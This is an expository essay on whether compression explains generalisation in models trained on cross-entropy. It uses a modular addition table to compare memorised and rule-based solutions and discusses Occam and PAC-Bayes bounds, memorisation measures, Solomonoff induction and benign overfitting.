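# Does compression explain generalisation? Compressed and memorised solutions under cross-entropy training

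## What compression, memorisation and generalisation mean

A model generalises when it predicts well on data it was not trained on. One explanation of good generalisation is compression. A model that captures its training data in a short description has probably found the regularity behind the data, which also holds for new data. A model can instead memorise its training data by storing the examples one by one. Language models and most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a score that depends only on how much probability the model gave to what occurred. A model can reach the same score on its training data by compressing or by memorising.

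One example is an addition table for the whole numbers from 0 to 112, where each entry is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 and 70 give 17. The table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Someone who doesn't know the rule needs $\log_2 113 = 6.82$ bits to write down each entry, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A learner sees 3,831 of the entries (30%) and has to predict the others.

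It can store the answers, which takes 3,831 × 6.82 = 26,128 bits, and more if it must also record which pair each answer belongs to. Or it can find the rule, which fits into a line of program text about sixty characters long. The length used here for the rule, 500 bits, is an assumption, and nothing below depends on the exact figure.

| | Stored answers | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to write the solution down | at least 26,128 | 500 (assumed) |
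| Errors on the 3,831 entries seen | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers on the 8,938 entries not seen | about 79, by luck | 8,938 |

Real networks reach both solutions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on 30% of this table. The network soon answered all its training entries correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen entries rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training entries. Training accuracy was perfect for most of that time, so it didn't indicate that the change was coming.

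The larger bit count is a worst case. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) use the same kind of count for division tables, multiplying the number of training examples by the bits per answer. They point out that a structured task may have a far shorter algorithmic description.

### Cross-entropy as a code length

Suppose a sender transmits a series of outcomes as zeros and ones, using a codeword for each outcome. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one ends. Using "0" as a codeword then rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half of the possible codewords. In general, a codeword of $L$ bits uses up a share $2^{-L}$ of the possible codewords. These shares, like probabilities, can't add up to more than 1. The best code gives each outcome a share equal to its probability, so an outcome of probability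 $p$ gets a codeword of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

Suppose a model assigns four outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly the right lengths, because an outcome with probability $p$ gets a codeword of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If the model is right, the average message is 1.75 bits long, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives all four codewords the same length. The average rises to 2.25 bits if the four outcomes in fact occur equally often. Both averages are cross-entropies. A cross-entropy is the mean of $\log_2(1/p)$ over the outcomes that actually occur, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each.

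Probabilities are rarely powers of one half, but arithmetic coding still gets close to the ideal message length. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, narrows it at every symbol in proportion to the probability the model gave that symbol, and then transmits a number inside the final interval. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling is Compression*, show that with exact arithmetic the whole message is less than two bits longer than the ideal. They conclude that training a language model on cross-entropy is the same as minimising the size of the files it would produce as a compressor.

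On the addition table, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers needs 6.82 bits per entry. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 needs 0.0145 bits per entry, or about 56 bits for the whole sample. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, that entry needs 19.9 bits, nearly three times as many as with an even spread. A network that has stored its sample and makes confident guesses on unseen entries can therefore have a higher loss on those entries than a network that has learned nothing.

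These counts all apply to a receiver that already has the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to include the bits needed to give the receiver the model. A two-part code sends the model first, and a prequential code lets the receiver train an identical copy as the items arrive.

### Lossless and lossy compression

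Lossless compression lets the receiver recover the original exactly. No lossless code can shorten every message, because there are fewer short messages than long ones, and a code that shortens some has to lengthen others. Every compressor therefore depends on assumptions about what its data will look like. When Delétang and colleagues ran their compressors on random data, none made the files smaller.

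Lossy compression gives up exact recovery and keeps what matters for some purpose. An MP3 file leaves out frequencies that most people can't hear.

Language models can be described as both lossless and lossy compressors, which causes some confusion. A language model combined with an arithmetic coder is a lossless compressor. But the trained weights alone generally don't reproduce the training text, so training is lossy in that sense. The blog post *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?* connects this lossiness with generalisation by comparing the distribution of the training examples with the distribution that the trained model represents. A language model generalises when it gives high probability to sentences that weren't in its training data, which may happen where the two distributions differ.

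The point is sound but doesn't explain much. The post counts any mismatch between the two distributions as loss, and hallucination is also such a mismatch, so being lossy can't be what makes the new sentences good. Their quality depends on which information the model drops. On the addition table, the rule reproduces every answer in the sample and drops only the record of which 3,831 entries the learner saw, which doesn't help with the other 8,938.

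### Data, weights and representations

People who say that a network compresses may mean any of three objects.

Compression can refer to the data or to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For the data, the measure is the code length given the model, which is the cross-entropy. For the weights, it is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. The two measures can differ greatly. Delétang and colleagues used the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. With the weights included, the total was fourteen times the size of the original.

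Not every weight needs to be written out in full, though. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) fix a code for the weights before seeing the data, then look for the best trade-off between training loss and code length. If disturbing a weight doesn't raise the loss, that weight needs only a few bits or none.

The remaining object is the internal representation of an input, which consists of the activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A representation is compressed if it keeps little information about the input beyond what the prediction needs. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of compression in language models and explicitly distinguishes it from using a language model as a lossless compressor. It estimates how much information the representation holds about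 the input and about the output, both from entropies rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the 7-billion-weight model OLMo2, training first increased the information in the representations and later reduced the information they held about the input.

A claim about one of these objects doesn't carry over to another without an argument, as the addition table shows. A pair of numbers takes 13.64 bits to write down and their sum takes 6.82, so a layer that holds only the sum has discarded half of the information in the input. On the training pairs, a network that applies the rule and a network that stores the answers can both end in such a layer. Their representations of these pairs are then equally compressed, but the descriptions of the two solutions differ in length by a factor of more than fifty.

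Achille and colleagues prove that, under a definition of information they introduce for the purpose, little information in the weights also limits the information in the activations. They also show that limited information in the activations does not guarantee little information in the weights. Measurements on representations alone give mixed results. Conklin and colleagues report that across six families of language models, better-compressed representations went with better benchmark results. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) instead reports strong correlations between compressed representations and accuracy that are positive or negative depending on the architecture and the dataset.

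### Generalisation, with and without a shift

Generalisation usually refers to performance on fresh data from the same distribution as the training data. The generalisation gap is the loss or error on fresh data minus that on the training data. A small gap doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that guesses at random on the addition table does equally badly on both and has a gap of zero. The goal is low error on fresh data. The error of the stored answers rises from 0 on the training data to 99.1% on fresh data, while the error of the rule stays at 0.

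These figures count only unseen entries, as Nanda and colleagues' tests did. This matters because the table is small. If the test could repeat entries from the sample, the stored answers would score 30.6% without any rule for addition.

Generalisation under distribution shift means performing well on test data that come from a different distribution than the training data. The four-outcome code above was the best possible code for one set of frequencies, but for another it was worse than a code that gives every outcome the same length. Delétang and colleagues measured the same effect on a larger scale. They trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights on Wikipedia text, and it compressed a larger body of Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained mostly on text, compressed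 both, so the harm a shift does depends on the model as well as on the shift.

Not every shift favours the rule. Stored answers are as good as the rule when the test contains only entries the learner has already seen. If the test switches to remainders after division by 97, the rule for division by 113 gives many wrong answers, however short it is.

### Memorisation

It is tempting to say that a model has memorised an example if it gets the example right. But the rule gets all 3,831 training entries right and has memorised none of them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, draws the line by leaving the example out. For a training sample $S$ and an example $i$ in it,

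$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{label of } i \text{ predicted after training on } S] - \Pr[\text{label of } i \text{ predicted after training on } S \text{ without } i].$$

Memorisation means predicting a training example correctly only because that example was in the training set. It can be scored as the probability of a correct prediction when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. A learner that stores the answers to an addition table scores 1 − 1/113 ≈ 0.99 on every entry, because it has to guess among 113 possible answers when an entry is left out. The score falls to 1 − 1 = 0 if the learner finds the rule for addition, since it can then work out the missing entry.

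Computing this score directly would mean retraining the model many times for each example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang instead trained models on random subsets of the data and compared those trained with an example to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more.

Feldman also shows that, in expectation, the average of these scores over the sample equals the generalisation gap in accuracy. Despite this link, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, distinguish memorisation from overfitting, though some earlier work equated the two. They use "overfitting" to mean that performance on unseen data gets worse as training goes on. A network could learn the rule and store a single misprint among the 3,831 training entries as an exception. It would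 have memorised that entry completely, since without it the network would have given the true sum, but it would still answer all 8,938 unseen entries correctly. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* calls this benign overfitting, where the damage stays close to the stored example. Feldman argues that for data with many rare cases, memorising can be necessary to come near the lowest achievable error.

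Verbatim recitation is different from memorisation as measured by the leave-out test. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied that test to text. They trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Stock-market notices written from a template, with many near-copies in the data, scored about 0.04, because a model can predict such a notice well whether or not it saw that particular copy. An unusual news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that a model may also produce a string it never saw, such as the answer to a sum, so the output alone doesn't prove memorisation.

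Their own remedy is to count the bits that a trained model saves on an example beyond those already saved by a reference model that approximates the true source of the data. This takes less compute than retraining, but it measures something slightly different. A reference model that can add needs no bits to encode the answers in the addition table, so a lookup table saves no further bits on them and counts as having memorised none of the answers. The leave-out definition gives the lookup table 0.99 per entry, which is the result we need when asking whether the learner can handle new entries.

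The claim that compression explains generalisation depends on three questions. Does a short description of the training data guarantee low loss on new data, or at least make it likely? Does minimising cross-entropy lead a network to a short description, given that 26,128 bits of stored answers and a 500-bit rule can have the same training loss? Is the short description always preferable, even when the test data come from a different distribution?

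## The argument that short descriptions generalise

The most direct argument that short descriptions generalise is a counting argument. Only a few descriptions are short, so if one of them fits a large sample, it is unlikely to do so by luck and will probably fit new data too. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations also learns to predict efficiently. A hypothesis here is anything that gives an answer for every input, such as the program for the addition table.

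### The Occam bound

The proof below follows *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in Kearns and Vazirani's 1994 textbook on learning theory, with a small refinement at the end.

The argument starts with a prefix-free code for hypotheses, chosen before seeing any data. Each codeword of $L$ bits uses up a share $2^{-L}$ of the possible codewords, so at most $2^L$ hypotheses can have codewords of $L$ bits or fewer. For $L = 10$, the limit is 1,024 hypotheses, whichever prefix-free code is chosen.

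A single bad hypothesis, one whose error rate on fresh examples is above $\varepsilon$, gets a random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. If the $n$ examples are independent, it gets all of them right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For example, a hypothesis that is wrong on 10% of the addition table has a chance of about $10^{-175}$ of fitting 3,831 random entries.

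The argument must cover every bad hypothesis at once, because the learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample and may pick a bad one that fits by chance. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With at most $2^L$ candidates, the chance that at least one bad hypothesis fits the sample is therefore below $2^L e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

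The refinement removes the need to choose $L$ in advance. Allow each hypothesis $h$, with codeword length $L(h)$, a failure probability of $\delta \, 2^{-L(h)}$. Since the shares add up to at most 1, the failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis without training errors then satisfies

$$\mathrm{error}(h) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

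For the addition table, $n$ is 3,831, and we take $\delta = 0.01$. The upper bound on the error rate is $(346.6 + 4.6)/3{,}831$, or 9.2%, for the 500-bit rule. For the stored answers it is 4.73, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

A description can also combine the rule with memorised entries. Suppose 100 entries in the sample contain misprints, and the learner stores them as exceptions to the rule. Each exception takes 13.64 bits to specify the pair and 6.82 bits to specify the answer.

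| Description | Bits | Guaranteed error on fresh entries |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 500 | at most 9.2% |
| The rule with 100 exceptions | 2,546 | at most 46% |
| Stored answers | 26,128 | none (the formula gives 473%) |

A larger sample doesn't lower the bound for the stored answers. Every new entry adds 6.82 bits to the description, so the bound stays at about $\ln 113 = 4.73$. Doubling the number of entries halves the bound for the rule. With the sample size here, the bound guarantees something only if the description is shorter than about 5,520 bits, or 1.44 bits per entry. Kearns and Vazirani let the description grow with the sample, but no faster than the sample size raised to a power below 1. As that power approaches 1, the number of examples their theorem requires goes to infinity.

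The bound is loose even for the rule, whose real error is zero. Lowering it to 1% would take 35,118 random draws, nearly three times the number of entries in the table. Reducing the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million, however, raises the bound only from 9.2% to 9.4%.

The bound also applies to the share of wrong answers, while training minimises cross-entropy. A similar bound for cross-entropy needs a cap on the loss, because a single confident mistake can add any number of bits. One way to cap the loss is to mix every prediction with a little uniform guessing. If 1% of the probability is spread evenly over the 113 answers, the loss on any entry is at most 13.5 bits.

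### From one hypothesis to a distribution over many

Often many hypotheses fit the data about equally well, and it is wasteful to pay for specifying exactly one of them. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee in which, with high probability, the error is low.) The learner fixes a prior $P$ over hypotheses before seeing the data, and afterwards chooses a distribution $Q$, from which it draws a hypothesis at random for each prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $Q$ at once:

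$$\text{average error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Both averages are over hypotheses drawn from $Q$. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln (Q(h)/P(h))$ over the same draws, and it measures how far the learner has moved from its prior. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis $h$, this term is $\ln(1/P(h))$, which is the code length $L(h)$ times $\ln 2$. The PAC-Bayes bound then reduces to an Occam bound with slightly different constants.

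Spreading $Q$ over many hypotheses improves the bound. Suppose that $2^{100}$ different programs of 500 bits all add correctly, and that $Q$ gives them equal weight. The bound then uses 400 bits instead of 500. When no hypothesis in $Q$ makes a training error, a sharper form of the theorem drops the square root and divides by $n$, and the guarantee improves from 9.3% to 7.5%. For a neural network, the many hypotheses are slightly different settings of the weights. Achille and colleagues relied on the same reduction when they counted few or no bits for a weight that can change without raising the loss. Bounds computed for real networks usually take this form.

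### What the bound needs

The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Someone who already knows the sample could assign the one-bit codeword "0" to the table of stored answers. The formula would then give an error bound of 0.14%, but the stored answers are wrong on 69.4% of random draws from the full table. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, discusses a version of this trick that puzzled philosophers of science. He answers that such guarantees hold before sampling and relative to choices made before sampling, so they don't carry over to a scheme devised after seeing the data. Picking the best of 1,000 codes after seeing the data is a milder form of cheating, and it can be corrected for by adding 10 bits to the description length, provided the list of codes was drawn up beforehand.

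Independence matters because the proof multiplies together a bad hypothesis's chances of getting each example right. Suppose the sample of 3,831 consists of 38 different entries, each copied about a hundred times. A bad hypothesis that gets one copy of an entry right gets the rest right too. The effective sample size is then 38, which is too small to give a guarantee for even the 500-bit rule. Text collections have this problem to some degree. The data of Zhang and colleagues, for example, contain near-identical stock-market notices. Sterkenburg mentions one statistician who thinks the independence assumption is quite realistic in some situations and another who is more sceptical.

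The guarantee assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, but it can weaken gradually when they don't. If no entry is more than $k$ times as likely in the test distribution as in the training distribution, the error rises by at most a factor of $k$. Nanda and colleagues tested only on unseen entries, which makes each of those entries 12,769/8,938 = 1.43 times as likely and raises the bound for the rule from 9.2% to 13.1%. (They also sampled without repeats, which makes it even harder for a bad hypothesis to fit the training data.) If the test contains only the 144 pairs in which both numbers are above 100, the factor is 89 and the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. If the correct answers themselves change, for instance to remainders after division by 97, the guarantee doesn't hold for any $k$.

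Low training error is the last condition. "Always answer 0" is an even shorter program than the addition rule, and it is wrong on 99.1% of the table. When training errors are allowed, the simplest version of the theorem is

$$\mathrm{error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a 500-bit hypothesis and 3,831 entries, the second term is 21 percentage points. A short description therefore limits only the generalisation gap. To have low error on fresh data, the hypothesis must also fit the sample.

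### Solomonoff induction

The Occam bound works with any code fixed in advance. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed one meant for all data. It uses a universal machine, which can run any program, and gives every program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count more. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, Solomonoff's method keeps the programs whose output begins with the symbols seen so far and adds up the weights of those that continue with each possible symbol. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

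The guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture is stronger than the Occam bound. If a program of $K$ bits can compute the probabilities of the source that produces the data, the mixture gives every sequence at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that the source gives it. So encoding the data with the mixture takes at most $K$ bits more than encoding them with the true source, however long the sequence gets. If a learner that uses the mixture predicts the answers in the addition table one after another, and the rule takes 500 bits on its machine, its total loss is at most 500 bits. It can give the right answer a probability of one half or less on at most 500 entries, since each of these adds at least one bit to the loss. The pairs may come in any order, and the proof doesn't assume independent draws.

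But nobody can carry out this procedure, because it requires knowing which programs will ever produce the required output, and no algorithm can decide that in general. The program lengths also depend on the choice of machine. Changing machines can add the length of a program that translates between them, which doesn't matter for an endless sequence but might well exceed 500 bits.

Choosing the single shortest description is not quite the same as averaging over all programs. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives conditions under which a two-part code and Bayes's rule select the same hypothesis. Roughly, the data must be typical of the hypothesis, and the hypothesis typical of the prior. If a fair coin happens to give only zeros, the shortest description uses a coin that always gives zero, but Bayes's rule with a suitable prior still selects the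 fair coin.

### Sutskever's argument from joint compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used these ideas in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley to explain unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data without labels. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises his argument as the claim that good compressors can become good predictors. PAC theory gives guarantees for learning from labelled data, but they don't explain why training on a large amount of unlabelled text should help with a different task later. Sutskever wanted to fill that gap, and notes on the talk, *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*, describe compression as playing the role for unsupervised learning that PAC guarantees play for labelled data.

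Let $X$ be the unlabelled data and $Y$ the data for the target task. Compressing $X$ and $Y$ together with a good compressor should take no more bits than compressing them separately, apart from a small constant. If they have something in common, it should take fewer, and the saving measures how much they share. For example, $X$ could be a sample of the addition table and $Y$ a sample of the matching subtraction table. If each rule takes 500 bits on its own but subtraction takes only 40 more once addition is known (both figures are assumed), describing the two rules together takes 540 bits instead of 1,000.

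The next step asks for the best possible use of $X$. Sutskever's answer is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity $K(Y \mid X)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $Y$ when it has $X$ as an input. No computable method can get more help from $X$ than this, except by a constant that covers the length of the method itself. Training methods don't normally take a whole dataset as an input, however. The argument gets around this with the identity

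$$K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y \mid X),$$

which is exact up to a term that grows only logarithmically. Whoever compresses everything together as well as possible has therefore also used $X$ as well as possible for $Y$. Finally, Sutskever treats a large neural network as an approximation to this ideal. Its weights are a kind of program, and training searches for weights that make the data cheap to encode.

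The first step applies to real compressors only if they can detect what $X$ and $Y$ share. The common file compressor gzip searches for repeats only within about the last 32,000 characters. If $X$ and $Y$ are the same random file of a million characters, the ideal description of both is hardly longer than that of one, but gzip saves nothing on the second copy. The optimality of $K(Y \mid X)$ and the identity above both depend on the ideal compressor, which is uncomputable. The claim that joint training lets a network extract everything useful in $X$ is an extrapolation from that ideal, so it needs experimental support.

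The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* reports an audience member's point that the analogy fails for data order, which matters when training a network but not for Kolmogorov complexity. Even with a perfect compressor, the argument shows only that the learner has got all the help that $X$ can give in predicting $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ share nothing, the predictions for $Y$ are no better than they would have been without $X$.

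### Learners that generalise while keeping their data

All of these arguments conclude that a short description leads to good predictions. They don't imply that good predictions require a short description, and some learners predict well without one.

The nearest-neighbour method stores every training example and labels a new input by a vote among the $k$ stored examples closest to it. Its description grows in proportion to the data, like that of the stored addition table. Yet as the data grows, and $k$ grows at a suitable rate, its error approaches the lowest achievable error for any distribution. Sterkenburg gives this guarantee little weight because convergence can be arbitrarily slow. A learner that memorises its examples and answers 0 everywhere else has a similar guarantee when the possible inputs can be listed one by one, because it will eventually have seen nearly every input it meets.

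Still, nearest neighbours can work well on modest samples when similar inputs have the same label. (On the addition table they don't, because changing one of the two numbers by one always changes the answer.) So the method exploits a regularity, but the size of the stored model doesn't reflect it. A prequential code does, because it encodes each label with the help of the examples before it, and most labels soon take very few bits. The counterexample therefore shows that a model doesn't have to be short to generalise, but leaves open whether its prequential code for the training labels has to be short.

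Benign overfitting is a stranger case because the model stores noise and still predicts well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues study linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit such data perfectly, and they analyse the one with the smallest overall size. They give conditions under which its predictions are nearly optimal even though it reproduces every random error in the training data. The number of directions in weight space that hardly matter for prediction has to be much larger than the number of training examples.

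A model can memorise noise and still predict well on new inputs. Suppose 100 noisy measurements depend on one real feature, and the model also receives 10,000 irrelevant features, each random and tiny. The irrelevant features form a different pattern in each example, so the model can use them to fit the noise in each measurement. A new input has yet another pattern, almost unrelated to the stored ones, so the memorised noise adds an error of only about 100/10,000, or 1%, of the noise variance to each new prediction. The model has stored 100 random numbers to full precision, which no short code could do.

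*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that in linear regression with squared error, we shouldn't expect fitting noise to be harmless in general. It shows that when the true relationship isn't linear, the smallest perfectly fitting model generally doesn't approach the best linear predictor.

In other problems, keeping information about the sample is both harmless and unavoidable. In stochastic convex optimisation, an algorithm uses a sample to choose a point with low average loss on fresh data, where the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the point. Livni proves in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) that for any learning algorithm there are problems of this kind in which the output must contain a lot of information about the sample. For algorithms that need the fewest examples, this information grows in proportion to the number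 of dimensions $d$. A guarantee based on information is then no better than the crude one that treats all possible outputs alike.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) measures the same thing without reference to the dimension. The examples are arranged in pairs, a coin flip decides which one of each pair goes into the training set, and the measure is the number of bits the trained model reveals about the coin flips. The paper shows that a learner within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable loss must reveal on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, or $1/\varepsilon$ when the loss is curved strongly enough. Reaching that accuracy takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples (or $1/\varepsilon$ in the strongly curved case), so an efficient learner reveals a fixed share of the information in the coin flips. For certain problems, the paper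 also constructs an adversary that can identify a significant fraction of the training examples from the model.

For any code fixed in advance, the average code length of the learner's output is at least the information that output contains about the sample. So in the problems above, no code makes the output of an accurate learner short, and neither the Occam bound nor PAC-Bayes can explain why it generalises. Other arguments can, for instance that replacing one training example hardly moves the chosen point. But these problems are worst cases constructed for the proofs. They rule out a general theorem that generalisation requires compression, but they don't establish whether language models are in the same position.

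A weaker converse holds for learning problems, though not for individual learners. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023), which builds on work by Board and Pitt (1990), shows that for many classes of rules that allow lists of exceptions, if some method can learn the class from examples, a compressing method can too. The compressing method runs a good learner and adds the learner's few mistakes on the sample to its output as exceptions, which gives a short description that fits the sample perfectly. The original learner may not have compressed anything.

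### Whether shortness does the work

Another objection is that the Occam bound, though valid, has nothing to do with simplicity, because its proof uses only the number of hypotheses under consideration. Judea Pearl noted in 1978 that he would have got identical results by replacing his simple hypotheses with an arbitrary set of the same size. Pedro Domingos made the same point against machine-learning practice in 1999. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper subtitled *The core argument*, quotes Domingos as saying that the theorems apply if we choose a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data and "by good fortune" one of them fits. The theorems give no basis for choosing that set.

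In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), Cosma Shalizi numbers all possible classification rules and considers only those numbered $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no larger than the sample size. With 3,831 examples there are 531 such rules. If one of them fits the sample, the bound on its error is about 0.3%, much lower than the bound for the 500-bit addition rule, even though most of these rules are enormous programs in the original numbering. "Rule number $m^{m^m}$" is itself a short description, which makes the example a weaker objection than it first appears. But a list of 531 rules drawn at random and written down before seeing the sample would give the same bound.

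Daniel Herrmann took this further in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses. He says it needs the same number of examples as an Occam algorithm that considers equally many simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the algorithm isn't well defined, since a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions and so there may be no most complex one. They add that starting with simple hypotheses has a practical advantage. Complexity has a lowest value, so a learner that knows nothing about the target can start there and raise the limit step by step until the target is included, but it can't start from the complex end in a comparable way. Shalizi finds their first reply unfair. He thinks Herrmann's algorithm is well defined but depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses, as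 Occam algorithms do. Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms don't justify a belief in simple hypotheses, though they regard the algorithms as useful tools.

Sterkenburg replies that the critics should consider the simplicity of a class of hypotheses rather than of a single hypothesis. The length of a single hypothesis depends on the language used to describe it, but the range of patterns a class can fit is an objective property. The standard measure of this range is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points that are not in a line in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Curves of the form $\sin \alpha x$ have only one adjustable number, but they can fit any labelling of arbitrarily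 many suitably placed points, so their VC dimension is infinite. For yes-or-no classification, training error is guaranteed to be close to true error, given enough data from any distribution, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. The guarantee is stronger when the dimension is smaller, so anyone who wants it has a reason to keep the class simple, without assuming that the world is simple. The guarantee does not ensure that the class contains a good hypothesis.

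This is a good answer to Domingos and Herrmann, but it doesn't fully support the compression argument. A network that can learn the addition table can represent both the rule and the stored answers. Both solutions belong to the same class, and VC-type capacity is a property of the whole class, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper addresses such rich classes by dividing them into a sequence of simpler ones, each with a weight fixed in advance. The learner minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the capacity of the subclass and shrinks as its weight increases. He argues that a learner must give up some fit for simplicity in this way to have guarantees for a rich class. Here too, a preference for simplicity is a strategy, so it can be a good one without being a true claim about the world.

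If every subclass contains exactly one hypothesis, only the weights matter and the penalty is again description length. The rule then gets a better guarantee than the stored answers because it was given a larger weight beforehand. Ordinary programming languages give the rule a larger weight, which seems sensible for arithmetic, but no theorem shows that this is sensible for every task.

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best chance of generalising. In his framework, a hypothesis is weaker if it is compatible with more possible cases. He recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, whatever its length, because it will hold in more of the larger tasks that the data could belong to. He proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no other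 criterion does at least as well as this one on every task and better on at least one. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest ones.

The Occam bound is compatible with this result, because it guarantees low error for a short hypothesis that fits the data, but not that the shortest one is the best choice. Bennett's theorem does count against the stronger claim that one should always prefer the shortest, but it assumes a prior on which all tasks are equally likely. On a prior that favours tasks with short programs, the shortest hypothesis could be the better choice.

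## What minimising cross-entropy rewards and what it leaves open

The Occam bound helps only a learner that ends up with a short description. Whether cross-entropy training pushes a network towards one depends on what the loss counts. A two-part code counts the bits for the model $h$ and the bits for the data given the model:

$$L(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_h(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

The sum on the right is the training cross-entropy times the number of examples. Plain cross-entropy training minimises this sum and ignores $L(h)$, so a long model costs no more than a short one. On the sample from the addition table, the two parts look like this:

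| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the 3,831 answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | almost none | 26,128 | 26,128 |
| Stored answers | 26,128 | 0 | 26,128 |
| The rule | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Storing the answers in the model takes the same 26,128 bits as sending them uncompressed, so it doesn't reduce the total. The training loss doesn't count the bits for the model, so the stored answers and the rule both have a loss of zero.

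In a real network, compressed and memorised solutions tie only approximately on training loss. The network always gives wrong answers a little probability, so its loss can keep falling as it gives the correct ones more. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so roughly penalises model complexity, but cross-entropy itself includes no such penalty.

### Charging for the weights

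Delétang and colleagues show how much the missing term can matter. They measured the compressed size of a gigabyte of Wikipedia text with and without adding the size of the network that compressed it, at two bytes per weight.

| Compressor | Size without the model | Size with the model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 211.3% |
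| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Including the model's weights in the compressed size reverses the order of the three networks. The largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte of text. If the compression rates stayed the same on more text, it would need about 1.6 terabytes to overtake the small transformer. Delétang and colleagues also trained transformers of various sizes on Wikipedia and found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more to the total than they save. On other kinds of data, Chinchilla compressed image patches to 48.0% and speech to 21.0% of their original size (the paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%), but with its weights included both totals are about 140 times the original.

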